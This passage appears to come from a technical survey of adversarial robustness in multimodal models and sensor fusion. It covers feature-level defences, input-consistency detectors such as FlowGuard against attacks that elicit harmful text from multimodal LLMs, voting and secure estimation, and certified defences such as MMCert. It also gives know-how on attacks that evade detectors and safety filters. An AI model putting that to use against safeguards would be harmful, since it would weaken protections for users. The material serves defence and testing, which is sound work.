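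The mean gain over the four training methods gives a better idea of what to expect. Under ordinary PGD at the larger of the two test budgets, it was 6.3 points on CMU-MOSEI, 12.5 on UR-FUNNY and 5.0 on AVMNIST.

All of these attacks changed features rather than raw inputs. In the raw-input test on CMU-MOSEI mentioned earlier, the four VARMAT models were right on 9.6, 50.0, 39.3 and 53.7 per cent of examples. The first of these models had scored 68.5 per cent under the feature attack. The test compared VARMAT only with models trained to shrink the product of feature and gradient size, so it doesn't show whether VARMAT improves on ordinary adversarial training when the attacker changes raw inputs.

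A penalty on gradients might also mask a weakness instead of removing it. In VARMAT's results, ten-step PGD always did more harm than a one-step attack. This is weak evidence against masking, which often reverses that order. The transfer check described earlier would be more reliable.

### Separating sound from images

Tian and Xu studied models that classify the event in a video clip from its sound and a single frame. They trained the sound and image features to be less similar, even though both describe the same event, by adding their cosine similarity to the loss. They argue that this makes the features for each kind of event cluster more tightly within each modality, so an attacker has to move them further to change the classification.

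They also clean up the features before fusion. A memory bank $M$ stores features from clean training clips, and the model rebuilds each new feature vector $f$ from a few of them by solving

$$\min_\alpha\; \|f - M\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \|\alpha\|_1.$$

The second term keeps most coefficients in $\alpha$ at or near zero. Changes that a few clean examples can't reproduce should mostly disappear from the rebuilt vector $M\alpha$. The model averages the rebuilt vector with the original, which worked better than using the rebuilt vector alone.

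The table shows accuracy on clips of musical instruments under a ten-step attack. "Class clustering" is an existing defence that draws the features of each class together.

| Model | Clean | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.5 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| Separated features and memory bank | 90.4 | 64.4 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Class clustering | 83.7 | 79.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
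| Image only | 81.7 | 81.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Sound only | 59.6 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 0.0 |

The defence helps in every column, but the defended model still scores lower with one attacked input than a model that uses only the other input. With attacked sound it scores 64.4 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for a model that uses only the image. With an attacked image it scores 27.9 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent for sound alone.

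Class clustering has the highest average accuracy across the three attack columns, but it hardly uses sound. An image-only model also does well on that average, because sound attacks can't affect it. Tian and Xu therefore propose a score that adds clean accuracy to the average accuracy under attack, then subtracts the same sum for the undefended model. On the instrument clips, their defence scores 26.6, class clustering 21.2 and the image-only model 16.0.

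This score reduces the bias but does not remove it. On the Kinetics-Sounds clips, class clustering scores 19.4 and Tian and Xu's defence scores 15.5, even though class clustering's clean accuracy of 64.5 per cent is lower than the image-only model's 66.1 per cent. Tian and Xu acknowledge that a defence can score well on their measure without learning from both modalities.

Later, Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested this defence and several others with a stronger attack on both sound and video. Methods that used adversarial training outperformed the rest by 10.9 per cent. Their own version of adversarial training needs less computation because it designs each change on a sample of frames and reuses it for neighbouring ones. It also makes the training attacks harder in cycles. It outperformed the next best method by about 2 per cent.

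Part of their attack deliberately makes the sound and image features less similar. A detector could look for this dissimilarity, but that probably wouldn't work for a model trained as Tian and Xu propose, where clean sound and images also have dissimilar features.

### Checking whether the inputs agree

Consistency checks use disagreement between inputs as a warning sign. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, developed one called FlowGuard for models that take text and images. It leaves the model unchanged and runs it three times, with the question alone, with the image and a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and with the question and image together. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first token of the answer. With $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{tv}$ for text, image and both, FlowGuard computes

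$$U_v = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{tv} \,\|\, P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{tv} \,\|\, P_v),$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_t \,\|\, P_v), \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(P_t) + H(P_v)\big] - H(P_{tv}).$$

The first two measure how far the joint prediction departs from the text-only and image-only predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $R$ measures how well the two separate predictions agree, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so $S$ is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is, on average, with one. An anomaly detector learns the usual range of these four numbers from ordinary questions and images, and flags anything unusual.

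Yeon and colleagues report that FlowGuard, a detector trained without examples of attacks, cut attack success from over 90 per cent to under 15 per cent, with less than 3 per cent loss of performance on harmless inputs. A classifier trained on examples of one attack detected that attack well but failed on others. But the attacks aimed to make models produce harmful text, so the results may not carry over to attacks that make a model misinterpret a picture.

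None of the four numbers is enough on its own to identify a manipulated input. If someone asks what colour a car is, the image should change the prediction a lot, so a large $U_v$ can occur without an attack. High agreement can also be misleading, because an attacker may make the text and image work together.

Cars with several cameras allow checks within one kind of sensor. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a detector on images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. Tampering with one camera's signal should make its image conflict with the neighbouring cameras' images or with the previous frame. A sticker on a real object may cause no conflict, because it can appear consistently in every view and frame. Checks across different kinds of sensor rely on the attacker being unable to make them agree. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated matching false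 camera and LiDAR data that produced a false detection in 85.5 per cent of 400 scenes.

A model can also use a gate that estimates how reliable each input is and weights it accordingly, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for camera-radar systems. How well this works depends on the training data. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) found that a gate trained only on clean data failed on severely degraded images, while one trained across a range of image quality remained fairly stable. Those images were degraded but not manipulated. The gate in the car experiment was trained on real attacks and still reached only 57.2 under a camera attack, compared with 85.1 for the odd-one-out network.

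### Testing a defence

Tests should assume that the attacker knows the defence fully. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on kitchen videos, transferred attacks made two defences look almost equally good. With altered video frames, the trained gate classified 22.7 per cent of clips correctly and the odd-one-out model 24.5 per cent. Under attacks designed against each complete model, they scored 6.2 and 16.8 per cent. If the defence includes a detector, the attack has to both cause an error and avoid detection, so its loss should reward both. Gradients should also pass through any clean-up step, such as a memory bank.

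As with an undefended model, the tests should cover every combination in the threat model, including modalities that the defence didn't train on. Swapping inputs is a simple first test. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaces the image, sound and text of an example with content from other examples, in all eight combinations. When all three were replaced, human annotators judged that a model should decline to answer in about 98 per cent of cases. When two were replaced, that fell to at most 4 per cent, because the remaining input was usually enough to answer from. A defence that relies on agreement between most of the inputs could fail here if the two false inputs agree. The replacements aren't optimised against the model, so a defence that passes still needs testing against attacks that are.

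A defender should also measure clean accuracy and false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 4 per cent of clean frames at ten frames a second raises a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average. That may be harmless if the model only shifts weight to its other sensors, as the odd-one-out model does, but a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable.

A defence that discards whichever input disagrees with the others could discard the only correct one. At night, for example, radar may detect a pedestrian who is invisible to the camera. Such scenes may be too rare to affect average accuracy on clean data, so the defender can collect clean scenes in which only one sensor supports the right answer and compare the model's accuracy on them before and after adding the defence.

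Comparing a defended model with single-modality models helps to reveal whether it has stopped using an input altogether. If attacks on sound barely reduce the defended model's accuracy, and its accuracy on clean inputs is no better than that of an image-only model, it has probably learned to ignore sound.

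## Proving a limit on what the attacker can achieve

A test can show that an attack works, but it cannot show that every attack fails. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the prediction. The simplest proofs are based on how many modalities the attacker controls. Others bound the effect of changing a few pixels, words or video frames.

### Counting votes

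Suppose each modality has its own classifier, trained and run separately, and the system takes the majority answer. An attacker who controls $q$ modalities controls $q$ votes and can't affect the votes from the other, clean modalities. The answer is right if the correct clean votes outnumber all the wrong votes, including the attacker's. Even if every clean classifier is right, the system needs at least $q + 1$ clean modalities, or $2q + 1$ in total.

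Two modalities are therefore too few to withstand one attack, because a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

Clean classifiers also make mistakes. Take a yes-or-no question and three sensors that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Without an attack, the vote is right if at least two sensors are right:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

If one sensor always votes wrongly, the other two must both be right, which happens 81 per cent of the time ($0.9^2 = 0.81$). The table extends the calculation to more sensors.

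| Sensors | Vote right, none attacked | One always wrong | Two always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 81.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.8% | 72.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 91.9% |

With three sensors, the vote under attack does worse than a single clean sensor. Like the odd-one-out defence, voting is useful mainly when the defender doesn't know which sensor the attacker can reach.

The 81 per cent figure also applies only if the attacker controls the same sensor in every scene. An attacker who can pick a different sensor in each scene will pick one that would have voted correctly. The vote is then correct only if all three sensors would have been right without the attack, which happens 72.9 per cent of the time.

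Nobody knows which votes are right while the system is running, but if all three sensors agree and the attacker controls at most one, the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. A two-to-one vote doesn't guarantee this. An object that misleads several sensors at once, like those described earlier, counts as corrupting several modalities.

### Recovering a system's state from attacked sensors

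Control engineers found the same limit for systems that change over time. Hamza Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied a system whose state $x$, such as a vehicle's position and speed, follows a known linear rule. At each time $t$, $p$ sensors report on it:

$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}.$$

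The attacker adds the vector $e^{(t)}$ to the readings. Its entries can take any value for the attacked sensors and are zero for the others. The set of attacked sensors never changes.

An observer can provably recover the state despite any $q$ attacked sensors exactly when every two different starting states would produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors. If the readings for two states differed on only $2q$ sensors, the attacker could make half of those sensors match the wrong state while the other half still matched the true one. Either state, together with $q$ attacked sensors, would then explain the readings.

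The number of attacked sensors must therefore be less than half the total. Almost all linear systems reach that limit, so they tolerate one attacked sensor out of three and two out of five. But "almost all" is a mathematical term here, meaning roughly that a system with randomly chosen numbers would qualify, and a real car may be an exception. Suppose two of its sensors measure position and the third measures speed. Two states with the same speed but different positions give different readings on only two sensors, so the car can't tolerate even one attack. If all three sensors measure position, it can tolerate one, because speed can be calculated from successive positions.

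The proof leaves out measurement noise. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes later methods that allow for bounded noise and for modelling errors such as delays. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives conditions for an attacker who also controls some of the actuators, the parts that move the system. Finding how many attacks a system tolerates may mean checking every subset of its sensors, which is quick for a car with five sensors but slow for a power grid.

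*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) applies the counting rule to $N$ sensors that measure the same quantity. The method finds the group of $N - q$ sensors whose readings lie closest to their average. If $N$ is at least $2q + 1$, every group of that size contains a clean sensor, so attacked sensors can't pull the average far without their readings differing from a clean one. The method needs numbers such as distances, so it could combine the outputs of a camera network and a LiDAR network but not their raw data.

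### Sensors that report a range

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading from an imprecise sensor as a range of possible values. A working sensor's range contains the true value, so if at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least $n - f$ of the ranges. Marzullo's algorithm returns the interval from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least $n - f$ ranges.

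Suppose a camera reports that the car ahead is 18 to 24 metres away, LiDAR reports 20 to 21, and an attacked radar reports 30 to 31. With $f = 1$, the result is 20 to 21 metres, and the radar must be wrong because its range doesn't overlap the result. A subtler attacker might make the radar report 23 to 25 metres. The camera's range then overlaps LiDAR's from 20 to 21 metres and the radar's from 23 to 24, so the algorithm returns 20 to 24. This attack widens the estimate, which still contains the true distance.

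With only the LiDAR and the first radar reading, the algorithm would return 20 to 31 metres. That interval also contains the true distance but may be too wide to act on.

If fewer than half of the sensors are wrong, the attacker cannot make the result wider than the widest range that any sensor reports. This limit helps only if the system can reject implausibly wide ranges. Marzullo showed that if it can't, limiting the width requires that fewer than a third of the sensors be wrong, so a system needs at least four sensors to tolerate one bad one. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that the algorithm performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

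Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer to check the proof that the interval always contains the true value. But he generally preferred a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because small changes in the readings cause only small changes in that method's output, while Marzullo's result can jump. If the radar in the example reports 24 to 25 metres, its range just touches the camera's and Marzullo's result is 20 to 24 metres. If the radar instead reports 24.1 to 25.1 metres, the two ranges no longer touch and the result shrinks to 20 to 21 metres.

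### Dividing the features among many small models

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, applied voting to individual features, such as pixels or the columns of a table. They divide the features among many small models, each of which sees only its own share. Changing one feature can change at most one vote, and changing one vote can reduce the winner's lead by at most two. The prediction therefore withstands changes to any

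$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{winner's votes} - \text{runner-up's votes}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

features. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller.) With 21 models and a vote of 15 to 6, the prediction withstands four changed features. The guarantee also holds if the attacker corrupted those features in the training data, which someone who has long controlled a sensor might do.

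Hammoudeh and Lowd used 115 models on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. At least half of the test images were classified correctly, with predictions that provably withstood changes to 11 of the 1,024 pixels. A two-round vote raised this to 13 pixels, and clean accuracy was then 62.4 per cent. Accepting a guarantee of 10 pixels raised accuracy to 75.0 per cent, still well below the roughly 92 per cent that Godfrey and colleagues' undefended classifier reached on the same kind of photograph. On a weather dataset with 128 features, accuracy was 76.1 per cent with a guarantee of four features and 85.3 per cent with a guarantee of one.

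Accuracy falls because no small model can use combinations of features that are split between models. For images, giving each model pixels spread evenly across the picture worked best. But an attacker who controlled the whole camera could then influence every vote. Giving all of the camera's pixels to one model would limit the attacker to a single vote, provided that enough other sensors supplied the information needed to answer without the camera.

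### How MMCert bounds the effect of changed elements

MMCert lets a single model use all the modalities together. It is a form of randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, two similar inputs produce largely overlapping sets of copies. The share of copies that receive a given label therefore can't differ much between the two inputs, whatever the model.

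Wang, Fu and colleagues make each copy of the input by keeping $k_i$ randomly chosen elements from modality $i$ and blanking the rest. The model classifies many copies, and the system outputs the most common label. They use the label counts to compute a lower limit $p_A$ on the probability that a random copy gets that label, and an upper limit $p_B$ on the probability that it gets the runner-up.

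Now suppose the attacker modifies $r_i$ of the $n_i$ elements in each modality. A copy that contains none of the modified elements is the same as before the attack. The probability of drawing such a copy is

$$\kappa = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

At worst, all the other copies switch from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's probability then falls by $1 - \kappa$ and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the answer can't change if

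$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \kappa).$$

The full theorem adds tiny rounding terms. Because $p_A$ and $p_B$ come from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Wang, Fu and colleagues set that chance at 0.1 per cent.

MMCert was tested on RAVDESS, a collection of clips in which actors speak with one of seven emotions. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 sound values. The model classified 100 copies of each clip, and each copy kept only five frames and 1,000 sound values. For more than 40 per cent of test clips, the answer was correct and provably withstood changes to eight frames and eight sound values, but the figure fell to zero for changes to ten of each.

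MMCert was compared with randomised ablation, an older method that treats all the inputs as one block. Randomised ablation drew 3,000 elements from the combined list for each copy, and it gave no guarantee when the attacker could change eight elements in each modality. One reason is that each sound value had a 3.8 per cent chance of being in a copy, compared with 1.3 per cent in MMCert, so a changed value affected more copies.

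The comparison also used too few copies for any clip to qualify under the older method, which needs a lead of 92 percentage points at this setting. Even a unanimous vote from 100 copies proves a lead of only about 83 to 87 points, so the comparison probably exaggerates MMCert's advantage.

In the second test, on KITTI Road, the model uses a colour image and a depth map to mark which pixels of a street scene show road. MMCert kept 9,000 of the 465,750 colour pixels and 1,000 of the depth pixels, and did better than the one-block method at every combination of limits.

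### When the attacker can change only one modality

MMCert's guarantee applies to an attacker with partial access if we set $r_i = 0$ for each clean modality, which then contributes a factor of 1 to $\kappa$. In the RAVDESS example with eight changed frames, clean sound raises $\kappa$ from 0.61 to 0.68 and lowers the lead needed from 78 to 65 percentage points.

The factor is 1 regardless of how many elements the copies keep from the clean modality. A defender who is sure that the sound is clean could therefore give the model all of it, which should improve accuracy without weakening the guarantee. Wang, Fu and colleagues did not try this, but their experiments suggest a milder version, in which the copies keep fewer elements from the modality that the attacker can change more.

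Even so, the guarantee covers only small changes within the attacked modality. The lead $p_A - p_B$ can't exceed 1, so no certificate is possible once $\kappa$ falls below one half. At the RAVDESS settings, a video-only attacker reaches that point after changing 14 of the 108 frames, less than half a second of video. A sound-only attacker reaches it after changing 55 values, or about 2.5 milliseconds of sound. Using only 100 copies lowers both limits.

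An attacker who controls the whole soundtrack can change every value in it, which makes $\kappa$ zero. A vote between separate classifiers can still give a guarantee if there are at least three modalities.

The lower bound described earlier, which Yang, Wei and colleagues derived for single-modality attacks, can also serve as a certificate. It covers small changes to the whole modality and needs no random copies. But it requires a proven upper limit on how fast the modality's features can shift the decision. Gradients measured at a few inputs don't provide that limit, because the gradient could be larger somewhere else within the attacker's reach.

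### Guarantees for images with text

MMCert counts changed elements, so a faint change to every pixel counts as changing the entire image. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, developed a guarantee that combines an $\ell_2$ limit for the image with a limit on the number of changed or added tokens in the text. Their method adds random noise to the image and replaces random tokens. If the text stays clean, the guarantee reduces to the standard one for images:

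$$\varepsilon = \sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets a given label, and the system keeps that label as long as the probability stays above $\tau$.

Delattre and colleagues also show that a defender can't prove separate limits for the image and the text and then assume both hold at once. An attacker could stay within each limit and still change the decision, as with the toy car's sensors.

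One test of the method used LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags harmful content, and memes whose text and picture are harmless separately but harmful together. A vote between a text classifier and an image classifier would miss all of these memes. An MMCert-style method gave no guarantees on them, because too few of the sampled copies still looked harmful.

On average, the new method's guarantee covered image changes of up to 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token, compared with 3.99 for a method that assumed clean text. These averages leave out memes for which no method gave a guarantee. With an image change of 0.5 and three added tokens, 38 per cent of the memes had a guarantee, and with five or more tokens almost none did.

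The image limits depend heavily on $\tau$, the fraction of a meme's noisy copies that must look harmful before the system flags it. Here $\tau$ is only 0.0046 per cent, which alone contributes 3.91 to the limit when $\sigma = 1$. Under a majority rule, where $\tau$ is one half, that contribution would be zero and the average limit would fall almost to zero. A low threshold may suit a filter that must not miss harmful content, but most classifiers couldn't use one.

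Even a limit of 4 is small compared with known attacks. Changing every colour value in a 336-by-336 image by 8/255, as in the attacks on LLaVA described earlier, produces an $\ell_2$ change of about 18.

### Guarantees against a car that turns or moves

Larger changes to the sensor data are easier to cover if the attacker has few ways to make them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certified camera-LiDAR detectors against rotating the car ahead or changing its distance. Either action alters many pixels and LiDAR points, but the attacker chooses only one number, the angle or the distance. The method divides the possible values into small steps and certifies each step, using separate noise levels for the two sensors. If $M$ is the largest change within a step for each sensor, the guarantee depends on

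$$\sqrt{\frac{M_{\text{camera}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{camera}}^2} + \frac{M_{\text{LiDAR}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{LiDAR}}^2}},$$

so a sensor that the attacker can't affect adds nothing.

In a driving simulator, the best result under rotation was a guarantee that the car would be detected in every case tested. When the predicted box also had to overlap the car well enough, the certified score was 53 per cent. These guarantees don't cover a sticker on the car or false LiDAR points.

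The noise can also vary within an input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives each dimension its own noise level and reports improvements of up to 182.6 per cent over earlier methods at large limits. If the attacker can reach only some inputs, a defender could put all the noise on those inputs, although the method was not designed for that purpose.

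### What a certificate costs

A smoothing certificate applies to the system that combines a model's answers for many altered copies of an input, not to the original model. The deployed system therefore has to make every decision by combining answers in this way. Ordinary models do badly on the altered copies, so Wang, Fu and colleagues had to retrain theirs on inputs with at least 95 per cent of the elements blanked.

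Delattre and colleagues ran 10,000 copies per example, which took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor for the full range of image and text limits. A faster version took 44 seconds but lowered the average image limit from 2.07 to 1.55. Both versions are too slow to use in a moving car. Hammoudeh and Lowd's small models needed about 7 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomised ablation.

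The guarantee for LLaVA-Guard covers a yes-or-no decision, but many multimodal models write free text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* notes that certifying fusion and text generation end to end remains difficult.

A prediction without a certificate may or may not be vulnerable to attack. A defender can narrow the uncertainty by directly attacking the same smoothed system, with the same limits. If 40 per cent of test inputs are certified correct and 65 per cent remain correct under the best attack found, accuracy under the worst attack is between 40 and 65 per cent. More copies may raise the lower figure, and a better attack may reduce the upper one.
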